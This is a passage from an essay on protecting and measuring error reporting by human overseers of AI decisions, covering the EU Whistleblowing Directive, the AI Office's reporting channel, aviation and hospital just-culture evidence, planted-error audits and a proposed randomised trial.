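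An internal report that the employer ignored is not enough by itself. An authority's inaction does not always count either, because the preamble says that closing a case as clearly minor can be an appropriate response.

### Retaliation and the burden of proof

The Directive prohibits retaliation of any kind. Its examples include dismissal, a poor appraisal, a transfer of duties, blacklisting and a failure to renew a temporary contract. A manager could present some of the milder ones as help. For example, a manager might move a caseworker to another team "for retraining" the week after she reports an impossible target. The move is retaliation if her report prompted it and it caused her unjustified harm.

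A manager's motive is hard to prove, so the Directive shifts the burden of proof. Once the reporter shows that she made a report and then suffered a disadvantage, the court or authority presumes that the disadvantage was retaliation for the report. Whoever imposed it then has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds".

Requiring the employer to justify what it did would help an overseer whose manager claims to have found her mistake in the logs rather than in her report. An employer can adopt the same rule for reports that the Directive does not cover by promising that any discipline within, say, a year of a report will need a written justification from someone outside the overseer's department.

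Employers cannot remove any of these rights through contracts or policies. A policy that requires overseers to complain internally before contacting an authority would therefore not bind someone with a valid report.

### The AI Office's channel

The European Commission's AI Office opened its own channel, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in late November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports and documents in any EU language, and staff can use a secure inbox to ask the reporter questions without learning the reporter's identity. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the reporter within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

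AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, adds that three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying details with third parties. It calls the framework promising but says it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice.

Most overseers cannot use the AI Office's whistleblower channel to report their own employers. It is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or to AI systems that the office supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says in *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* that the channel also covers deployers, but only for systems under the office's direct supervision. A benefits office would rarely qualify, so a caseworker who wanted to report hers would have to go to the national authority. She might be able to use the AI Office's channel to report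 the developer of the eligibility checker, if the developer built it on its own model.

The AI Office also runs a complaints form that anyone can use. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to give their names, and it too covers only systems within the office's remit. National authorities accept complaints from anyone under Article 85 of the Act. An overseer is generally better off using a whistleblower channel, because the Directive makes protection depend on how she reported.

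### Four reports

These invented reports are set in early 2028, when the Act's rules for benefits and recruitment systems will apply.

| Report | Protection under the Directive | What depends on the employer's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker admits that she approved a wrong decision | Probably none | Whether she faces discipline for the mistake |
| Another caseworker complains that his target leaves 20 seconds for a two-minute check | Probably yes | Whether he faces discipline for the records he did not read |
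| An analyst reports that the office never notified anyone of a serious incident | Yes | Very little, unless she helped to hide it |
| A recruiter reports a wrong rejection that she caught in time | None | Everything |

The first caseworker has not reported a breach, because the Act places its duties on providers and deployers, and an overseer who misses an error does not break it. She might qualify for protection if she described the same event differently. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and the Directive covers breaches of that law. Her report that she approved a wrong decision may also reveal a breach if she adds that the system attaches strangers' incomes to people's records. Her protection should not depend on knowing the law well enough to add that detail, so her employer should promise to treat both versions alike.

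The second caseworker has a good case. The target may breach the deployer's duty under Article 26(2) to support its overseers. His employer could reply that the Act sets no minimum time for each decision. But he needs only reasonable grounds, and he can also argue that the target defeats the purpose of human oversight even if no rule explicitly forbids it.

The employer might also try to dismiss his complaint as a personal grievance. The preamble lets member states send grievances to other procedures, but only if they concern a conflict with another worker and affect only the person complaining. A target that leaves claimants' records unread also affects the claimants. EU health and safety law protects workers who ask their employer to reduce hazards to workers. That might help a moderator whose quota of violent videos is making her ill, but it does not obviously cover a caseworker worried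 about claimants.

The Directive fits the analyst's report best. Suppose she knows that a man went to hospital after the system stopped his payments, and that her managers decided not to tell the provider or the authority. The office has broken Article 26(5), and the Directive also covers information about attempts to conceal a breach. If the office did tell the provider and the provider kept quiet, she could report the provider, because the Directive covers organisations that people deal with through their work. She would keep her protection even if the incident turned out not to meet the legal definition of "serious", provided she had reasonably believed that it did. Such a belief would often be reasonable because the definition is so unclear.

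The authority might still do little with her report. Member states can let authorities close cases that are clearly minor, and the preamble mentions notification duties among the "ancillary" rules whose breach may take up too much of an authority's time. A notification that arrived two days late might count as minor, though a concealed hospital admission hardly would. The analyst would keep her protection against retaliation even if the authority closed the case.

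An employer would want to hear about even the first rejection like the one the recruiter saw, but nobody broke a rule in her case, so only the employer's policy protects her if she reports it. If she noticed 20 similar rejections, she might reasonably suspect that the system did not meet the Act's requirements, and the Directive could then apply.

The Directive protects people who accuse an organisation of breaking the law. Most reports of near misses and admitted slips contain no accusation, so the Directive does not cover many of the reports that a just culture most needs.

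### Discipline for the reporter's own part

Some overseers will report a breach they helped commit. Suppose ten loan officers at a bank have been signing off on batches of credit decisions without opening the applications, and one of them reports the practice. The bank is not allowed to punish her for reporting it, but it is less certain whether the bank can punish her for failing to open the applications herself.

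Article 21 of the Directive removes liability for making the report. It also removes liability for obtaining the information, unless she committed a separate crime to get it. For example, she could copy files that she does not normally use if they showed the breach. But it leaves in place any other liability for acts that were unrelated to the report or unnecessary for revealing the breach, and she did not need to sign the batches to reveal them. Under the preamble, employers may also still take decisions that the report did not prompt. In principle, then, the bank can discipline her for her own part, and the Directive does not stop a prosecutor from charging her.

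If the bank disciplined her but not her nine colleagues, the reversed burden of proof would make it hard for the bank to show that the unread applications were the real reason. Its position would be much stronger if it gave all ten the same warning, or could prove that it had opened an investigation before she came forward.

The hardest case is one in which the bank learned of her conduct only from her report. Under Article 21, the employer must prove "duly justified grounds" for its action, and the bank might do so by showing that her conduct was serious. Under the stricter test in the preamble, the employer should show that its action "was not linked in any way" to the report. The bank could hardly show that, since it would not have known about her conduct without the report. Only the article is binding, which favours the bank, but a court could use the preamble to interpret it.

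Aviation's rules are clearer on this point and protect the reporter better, since her employer may not use her own report against her unless her conduct crosses the threshold in Article 16(10). An employer of AI overseers can add the same promise to its policy, because the Directive sets only a minimum. Under such a policy, a panel would classify the loan officer's conduct in the usual way, and the bank would discipline her only if the panel found recklessness. Even then, the bank should count the report in her favour and treat her no more harshly than colleagues who stayed silent.

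A promise like this could help someone who reports only because an audit is due next week. The European Commission's leniency policy similarly reduces fines for companies that report cartels they belong to. The case for leniency is weaker if the loan officer invented the practice and taught it to the others.

### Measure 8.3 of the code of practice

Some AI developers have made a broader promise about how their staff handle risk, in the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how three of the code's measures are related. Measure 8.1 requires a company to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and checks its systemic risks (the large-scale risks of the most powerful models). Measure 8.2 requires it to give those people enough staff, money, information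 and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture" and ensure that the same people take "a reasoned and balanced approach to risk".

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies should, for example, periodically remind employees of the policy that protects whistleblowers and let staff challenge decisions internally. These steps would make it easier to speak up about a dangerous model, but a company could take both and still dismiss a reviewer who admits to approving the wrong action by mistake.

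The October report is of limited help with this gap. It compares all three measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, but concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification.

The code also covers very few overseers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code is not legally binding, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. That chapter does not cover a benefits office, hospital or bank that only uses such a model. The measure could matter to someone who supervises AI agents inside a company that has signed the code, such as a person who approves what the agents may do during a security test. But its requirement of a balanced approach is aimed at people who manage systemic risk, and a junior reviewer may not be one of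 them.

A company that signs the code still has its duties to whistleblowers. According to the text reproduced in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), other EU laws complement the chapter, so staff keep their rights under the Directive.

### One reporting channel or two

Most large employers must have a whistleblower channel anyway, so they could also use it for overseers' errors. An overseer would then not have to decide whether she is reporting a breach before she fills in a form. She cannot be expected to do so when, as the four reports suggest, the answer can depend on a date in the AI Act or on one sentence about data protection. The Directive's preamble warns that people who do not know how to report, or whether the law will protect them, may not report at all.

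Having separate channels for near misses and whistleblowing could also leave a worker unprotected. If the caseworker with the 20-second target used the near-miss form, his employer might later argue that he had not reported through the whistleblower channel, and he should not have to win that argument in court. The Directive defines internal reporting broadly, as any communication of a breach within the organisation, but it ties protection to the channels and procedures it sets out.

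The word "whistleblower" may frighten off someone who only wants to say that she clicked the wrong button, because it suggests an accusation, a lawyer and a break with her employer. This is a guess about how people react, but the legal procedure gives her some reason to be wary. If her report attributes a breach to a colleague, he gains the rights of an accused person, including the right to be heard and to see his file. That procedure is proper if he hid a serious incident, but excessive if he overlooked the same wrong income figure as she did.

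The two kinds of report also need different records and different staff. The Directive requires organisations to keep a record of each report for as long as necessary, and its preamble says authorities should be able to use reports as evidence. A safety team wants to delete the reporter's name once it has no more questions. Its analysts need to know the overseers' job, while whoever handles a suspected breach needs to know the law.

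There is some evidence that people value a dedicated route for serious concerns. AIWI surveyed staff at leading AI companies and quotes one who said an established channel would make whistleblowing more normal and expected. However, AIWI campaigns for such channels, and people who worry about a frontier model are in a different position from a caseworker with a queue of files.

The best arrangement is probably a single form with two procedures for handling reports. Its title could be plain, such as "Report a problem with an AI decision", and avoid the word "whistleblower". The employer would designate the form as an internal channel under the Directive, so that nobody lost protection by choosing the wrong channel. Every full report would be acknowledged within seven days, whatever it turned out to be. The quick menu that overseers use to log routine errors they catch would stay separate,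 because otherwise the office would have to acknowledge hundreds of these entries a month.

An analyst would then sort the reports. Slips and near misses would stay with the safety team. If a report might reveal a breach, the analyst would tell the overseer what that meant and ask for her consent to pass it to the person who handles whistleblowing. The Directive requires her explicit consent before anyone outside the authorised staff learns who she is. If she refused, the analyst could pass on the facts without anything that would identify her. If someone was still at risk, the employer would have to act on those facts at once.

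Because the safety team sorts the reports, it could bury an awkward one by classing it as a near miss. Overseers should also be able to go directly to the whistleblowing officer, and the form should list the outside authorities, which the Directive already requires employers to explain. A small employer could have an outside party, such as a trade union representative or an auditor, receive the reports, as the European Parliament and Council suggest in the Directive's preamble. That person would need some training in the overseers' work, or they would treat every report as a legal problem.

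## Judging whether the scheme works

A reporting scheme for overseers should bring in reports that people would not otherwise have made and reduce the number of wrong outputs that get through. There is good evidence from aviation that reports rose when countries rewrote their reporting rules, though they usually changed several rules at once. The evidence that accidents then fell is much weaker, and a study of US hospitals found no clear safety benefit from just culture, so an employer has to measure whether its own scheme works.

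### Reports after the European regulation

The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) shows that states sent just over 200,000 reports to the central European database in 2015, the year the regulation began to apply, and 291,458 in 2019, an increase of roughly 45%.

Air traffic grew over the same years, so some of this rise would have happened anyway. To estimate how much, consultants used the trend from 2009 to 2015 and variables such as traffic to forecast reporting without the regulation. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) says that actual reports exceeded the forecast in every branch of aviation with a duty to report. The reports were also about 10% more complete.

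It is hard to tell how much of this was due to just culture. The regulation also widened the duty to report, set common standards, and required organisations without a reporting system to create one. Voluntary reports would be a better sign of trust, but most states store them with mandatory ones and cannot easily separate the two.

Protection was also patchy. Eleven states had not designated the body that is supposed to enforce it, and only seven had any arrangement with their judicial authorities. At an industry workshop, 4 of 31 participants knew of a just culture body in their own country. Reports still rose, so either the formal promise of protection was enough to encourage reporting or much of the increase had other causes.

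The regulation did less to improve what happens after a report arrives. At the same workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what authorities did with their reports. Authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them, and the consultants found that states had taken few corrective actions as a result.

Accidents fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards. In the consultants' model, the rate would have stayed flat without the regulation. But the rate had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and other safety measures were in force at the same time. The European Commission says that it can draw "no firm conclusions" about accidents, but also says that the regulation contributed to the fall to some extent. Such a contribution is plausible, because more reports should reveal more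 hazards, but the data do not establish it. The Commission also estimates that benefits exceeded costs by 14%, but that gain would disappear if the true benefits were an eighth smaller.

### Denmark's change of law

Denmark is a more revealing case because reporting there has both risen and fallen. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by a director of the Danish civil aviation authority, recounts that in 1997 the authority had to disclose the contents of reports under freedom of information law. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level.

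Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, people who report an event within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline over it, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaching the reporter's confidentiality is an offence, and so is failing to report. The employer can still retrain a controller or take them off duty after a report, but only for safety, not as punishment.

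The best-known result comes from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic service. GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group, relays his account that air traffic control reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Denmark's official figures are consistent with this. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives a total of 3,617 reports from all of aviation in 2002, of which about 24%, or roughly 870, were on air traffic. Reports of flight operations rose by only a little over 75%.

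The sixtyfold increase is too large to dismiss, but protection may account for only part of it. The same law made reporting compulsory, and the authority gave controllers a list of events to report. The list included equipment failures and small deviations from procedure, so many of the 900 reports may describe minor events that nobody had asked about before. The fall after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because disclosure was the obvious change that year. But accident investigators responded by no longer sending the authority supplementary information, which may also have lowered the count.

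The increase outlasted the publicity. By March 2007 the authority had received 20,722 reports under the new law, or about 3,700 a year.

A voluntary reporting programme for air traffic controllers in the United States suggests that compulsion is not the whole explanation for the rise in reports. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2012 that the programme had brought in far more voluntary reports than controllers had filed in the past, and officials at NASA's reporting system found them more candid and detailed. However, the new channel may simply have been easier to use. Dekker and Laursen write that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports, but one of their examples is Nørbjerg's account, so their claim rests partly on the same Danish evidence.

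Employers of AI overseers should not expect reports to increase as much as they did in Denmark, because air traffic controllers usually know when two aircraft have come too close, but overseers seldom find out that they approved something wrongly.

### Studies in hospitals

The largest comparison of hospitals is discouraging. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, combined a survey of US hospitals with public quality ratings and data on safety culture. Of the 270 hospitals that responded, 211 had adopted just culture. According to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*, more than half reported a positive effect and 27% saw no apparent effect. But Physician's Weekly (2018) quotes Edwards as finding no more correlation between just culture and public measures of safety than chance would produce.

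The study undermines the assumption that announcing a just culture policy is enough to improve safety, but it does not prove that just culture fails. Each hospital reported its own adoption, which could mean anything from one training session to a complete change in how it disciplined staff. With 211 hospitals that had adopted just culture and only 59 that had not, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Hospitals that adopted just culture may also have started with worse problems.

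In a study of one English hospital trust, *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) interviewed 13 doctors, five medical students and two managers, and observed five meetings that reviewed incidents or deaths. The meetings were largely fair. In the trust-level reviews, participants left out staff names, and the chair usually began by saying the aim was to understand what had happened, not to assign blame.

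But no junior doctors attended those reviews, and many of the 20 people interviewed did not know how the process worked. Some feared that investigators would make them scapegoats or treat them unfairly because of their race. Only three had heard the term "just culture", and they defined it differently. The researchers relied on volunteers at a single trust, interviewed no nurses and did not measure reporting, so they could not show whether fear reduced it. Their findings still give an employer a good reason to let overseers sit in on a review before they are involved in one.

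ECRI's figure that 60% of healthcare workers see a non-punitive response to error comes from a long-running survey by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality. The survey measures what staff believe rather than what happens to them. ECRI and its co-authors also claim that committed organisations can improve their rate of punitive responses by as much as 35% in a year. That figure is a best case, and the co-authors come from The Just Culture Company, founded by David Marx, which has an interest in reporting large improvements.

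Aviation collects enormous numbers of reports even though ECRI ranks it among the most punitive industries. People may report because the law requires it, even when they expect punishment. If so, an employer cannot use the number of reports to prove that it treats people fairly.

### Why the number of reports can double

An increase in reports is not always a healthy sign, although GAIN Working Group E says organisations should see it as one. In Denmark, after the authority began a campaign against runway incursions in private aviation in autumn 2002, the number it recorded rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9. Pilots may have made more mistakes in 2003, or the campaign may have taught them to report incursions. The later fall looks like real progress, because Christensen traces most of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout, but pilots could also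 have lost interest in reporting.

For AI overseers, the ambiguity is easier to see if the number of reported wrong approvals is written as a product:

Reports = outputs × share that are wrong × share of those missed × share of misses the overseers learn about × share of those they report

In the invented office with 60 missed errors, the number of reports is 10,000 × 3% × 20% × 25% × one third, or five. Doubling any one of the last four factors would raise it to ten.

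| Factor | Now | Change that doubles the reports | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are wrong | 3% | An update raises it to 6% | Random audit |
| Wrong outputs that overseers miss | 20% | Tired overseers miss 40% | Planted errors |
| Misses that overseers learn about | 25% | The office starts telling them about successful appeals | Count of appeals and complaints passed on |
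| Known misses that they report | One in three | Two in three, because they trust the scheme | Reports compared with decisions they cancelled themselves |

The first two changes are bad and the last two are good, but only the last is evidence that the promise of protection has worked.

The software can help measure that last factor, because it records when an overseer approves a decision and later cancels it. If overseers cancelled 40 of their own decisions in a month and reported ten of them, the rough reporting rate would be 25%. An analyst would have to exclude cancellations with innocent causes, such as a claimant sending new documents. The safety team should analyse the records using codes instead of names and publish only totals. If managers used the records to find people who had not reported, overseers would soon stop cancelling their mistakes, which would harm the families concerned.

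These measures can also test the objection that protecting people from punishment makes them careless. If it did, overseers would report more of their mistakes but also miss more planted errors.

### The size of an audit

Suppose the office hopes its scheme will reduce wrong approvals from 0.6% of outputs to 0.45%, a fall of a quarter. It could check a random sample before the scheme starts and another a year later. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The sample needed in each period is then approximately

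n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.006 and 0.0045, n is about 36,000. An office that produces 10,000 outputs a month would have to check all of them for more than three and a half months, twice. At two minutes each, every round would take 1,200 hours.

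The sample is so large because wrong approvals are rare and almost every check confirms a correct decision. Each planted error tests whether overseers catch mistakes. By the same formula, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80% to 88% takes about 325 planted errors per period.

Those two examples don't compare the methods fairly, because they involve improvements of different sizes. If the AI makes as many errors as before, a fall in wrong approvals to 0.45% means that overseers catch 85% of errors. Catching 88% would reduce wrong approvals to 0.36%.

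| Improvement in catches | Wrong approvals | Outputs to audit per period | Planted errors per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 85% | 0.6% to 0.45% | About 36,000 | About 900 |
| 80% to 88% | 0.6% to 0.36% | About 13,000 | About 325 |

Either way, planted errors need about one-fortieth as many cases. If the office has 20 overseers, 325 planted errors over three months would give each of them slightly more than one a week. At 45 seconds per case, reviewing all 325 would take about four hours of staff time.

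These figures assume that each case is an independent test. If some overseers are much better than others, the office needs more cases, or should at least compare the same people before and after.

A small audit is still useful because it finds real errors, while planted ones only test for faults that somebody has already imagined. But it measures the trend imprecisely. If the office checked 3,000 outputs and found 18 wrong approvals, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.36% and 0.95%. The office would learn more by investigating the 18 cases than by comparing their number with last year's.

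Auditors also make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct outputs, an error rate of 0.6% would look almost twice as high. A second person should therefore check every case the first auditor flags. Auditors should record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, or they may miss the same errors as the overseers.

### Whether planted errors damage trust

An overseer may reasonably see a planted error as a trap, because an employer that promised not to punish honest mistakes is now testing, without her knowledge, whether she makes them. The scheme depends on trust, and the damage to that trust could outweigh the value of the data.

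The usefulness of planted errors probably depends largely on what happens to an overseer who misses one. If her manager sees her score, planted errors become a secret exam, and overseers have good reason to warn each other about them. If only the safety team sees her result and it reports only totals for the whole office, a miss has no consequences for her. The employer should rule out using individual results for discipline or appraisal, in the same document that promises protection to people who report errors.

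This conflicts somewhat with the need to judge competence by audits that sample everybody's work. An employer could use planted errors to judge competence too, but doing so while also using them to evaluate the scheme would be a mistake. An overseer who fears for her job will look harder at anything odd, so the catch rate will measure how she behaves when tested.

The office can also reduce the suspicion by telling everybody roughly how many planted cases to expect and by asking experienced overseers to write them. As soon as the overseer has decided, the software should show her that the case was planted and what the error was, so that she learns from it and does not worry that a real family was affected. The cases must be about invented people, and the software must be unable to send their letters or payments. Time spent on planted cases should count towards the daily target.

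Even a well-run programme may overstate how many errors people catch, because planted cases can look artificial. The office could ask overseers to mark cases they suspect are planted, and replace those they recognise too easily. It should also compare the planted cases with the real errors its audits find, because a 90% catch rate on misspelt names is weak evidence that overseers would notice another person's income in a file.

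The employer can measure whether overseers come to resent the tests. It could introduce planted errors in half of its teams first, and ask all the teams the same questions about trust before the introduction and three months after it. If trust fell only in the teams with planted errors, the employer should change the programme or rely on audits for a while.

### Six measures to track

No single figure can describe the scheme, but a safety team could follow these six without much extra work.

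| Measure | How to calculate it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per overseer | Reports per 10,000 outputs, and the share of overseers who reported anything in the past year | Two or three people file nearly everything |
| Share of self-reports | Reports of the reporter's own mistake, divided by all reports | People report the AI and their colleagues but hardly ever themselves |
| Time to feedback | Median number of days until the reporter hears what the team found | The wait grows, or many reporters never hear |
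| Fixes made | Faults repaired that have not returned, divided by faults found | Most cases end with a reminder to be careful |
| Discipline after reports | Every penalty, transfer or lost contract within a year of a report | Reporters fare worse than colleagues whose similar mistakes came to light in other ways |
| Trust | The same survey every year, with the response rate | Managers are much more positive than overseers, or fewer people answer |

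The most direct sign of whether people feel safe is the share of reports that are about their own mistakes. FlightGlobal reports that when EUROCONTROL began collecting voluntary reports of air traffic incidents, most came from pilots, which raised concern that controllers at some organisations feared their employers or the courts. An AI scheme that received 200 reports about faulty outputs and none about wrong approvals should raise the same concern.

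The number of reports should not be a target. GAIN's guide suggests publishing how much each part of an organisation reports, to show that others trust the system, but warns against monthly quotas. An overseer who has to file a set number of reports will report trivial things to reach that number.

When reports are few, the safety team needs to know why. Christensen lists four influences on whether people report an error, which are whether they see any benefit in reporting, fear the consequences, know the system exists, and find it easy to use. The team could ask overseers about all four in a short survey. If the obstacle is a form that is hard to use, more assurances about trust from the chief executive will not help.

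The discipline figures need careful reading because a small employer may have only one or two cases a year. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2011) assessed whether ten hospitals based their response on the quality of a person's choice rather than the severity of the outcome. An employer could check the same thing by grouping past cases with similar conduct and seeing whether people received heavier penalties when somebody was harmed.

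### Choosing a trust survey

Hospitals already have a survey for this purpose. *Development of the Just Culture Assessment Tool (JCAT)* (Petschonek, Burlison and colleagues, 2013) introduced a questionnaire that covers feedback, openness, fair treatment, the quality of the reporting process, continuous improvement and trust.

*Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* (Logroño, Al-Lenjawi and colleagues, 2023) used an adapted version with 212 nurses at a large hospital in Qatar. Their answers were 88.44% favourable on continuous improvement, but only 68.30% on trust and 52.55% on fair treatment. An employer that looked only at the overall score of 75.44% would miss that nurses could believe their hospital learns from errors and still doubt that it will treat them fairly when they make one.

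The study's results may also depend on the questions it asked. An earlier survey of nurses in Qatar, which used a different questionnaire, found only 23% positive about how their hospitals responded to error. The hospitals and dates also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the two results came from the questions. But an employer that changed its questionnaire partway through the scheme could not tell whether trust had improved.

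Survey scores can also rise without the scheme improving. Staff may give more favourable answers after a training course because they have learned what the organisation wants to hear. AHRQ's webcast *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital SOPS Results* (2016) presents initiatives that raised scores for a non-punitive response to error, but neither its summary nor the study in Qatar shows whether people with higher scores reported more of their own mistakes. A survey of AI overseers is therefore most useful alongside the figures for self-reports and discipline.

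Anonymity is difficult in a small office. With 20 overseers, each person's answer changes the result by five percentage points, and a breakdown by shift could identify individuals. Several small employers could have an outside body run the survey and give each employer only its own total. The response rate also matters, because the people who trust their employer least may not reply.

### A trial among AI overseers

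These studies concern pilots, controllers and hospital staff, and none of them separates the effect of protecting people who report errors from the effects of the other changes introduced with it. A large employer of AI overseers could run a trial to separate them.

A benefits agency with 26 offices that all use the same eligibility checker could test the protection in a trial. For the first six months, every office would have the short form, a safety team and regular feedback. Researchers would then randomly choose 13 offices to receive the written promise of protection, with the independent panel and the limits on using logs for discipline. The other 13 would receive the same promise six months later. Since all the offices would already have the form and the feedback, any difference that emerged between the two groups should be due to the protection. The trial has to assign whole offices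 because caseworkers would soon hear about a promise made to a colleague in the same office.

The main result would be the share of self-cancelled mistakes that overseers report. Suppose this share is 25% without protection and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. They would need about 150 such mistakes in each group if every mistake were independent, but people in the same office tend to behave alike. If 5% of the variation in reporting lay between offices, and each office produced 30 of these mistakes during the trial, each group would need about 365 mistakes and therefore 13 offices.

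Detecting whether overseers also catch more errors would take a larger trial. A rise in the catch rate from 80% to 88% requires the equivalent of about 325 independent tests per group to detect. With the same variation between offices, 13 offices per group could never provide the equivalent of more than 260, however many errors the researchers planted. Twenty offices per group would be enough, with about 84 planted errors in each office. Measuring every office's catch rate beforehand would reduce the number of offices and planted errors needed.

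The trial would leave half of the overseers unprotected for six months, which some people would object to, but those overseers would be no worse off than before and would then get the protection. The employer should promise everyone not to discipline anybody on the basis of data collected for the trial. It would also be sensible for an outside committee to review any dismissal during the trial and to extend protection to all the offices early if the results were already clear.

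A more serious weakness is that the trial is too short. Overseers may not believe the promise until they see a colleague report a bad mistake and keep her job, and in some offices that might not happen within six months. If reporting did not rise, the researchers could not tell whether protection had failed or nobody had yet seen it work. They should record when each office has its first serious self-report and how the employer responds, and keep measuring for at least a year after the last offices join.

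An employer with a single office could run such a trial only by joining with others. For example, ten councils that use the same software could agree on a common form, survey and set of planted errors, then introduce protection in a random order. If they had too few offices for a firm answer, another group could still add their figures to its own.
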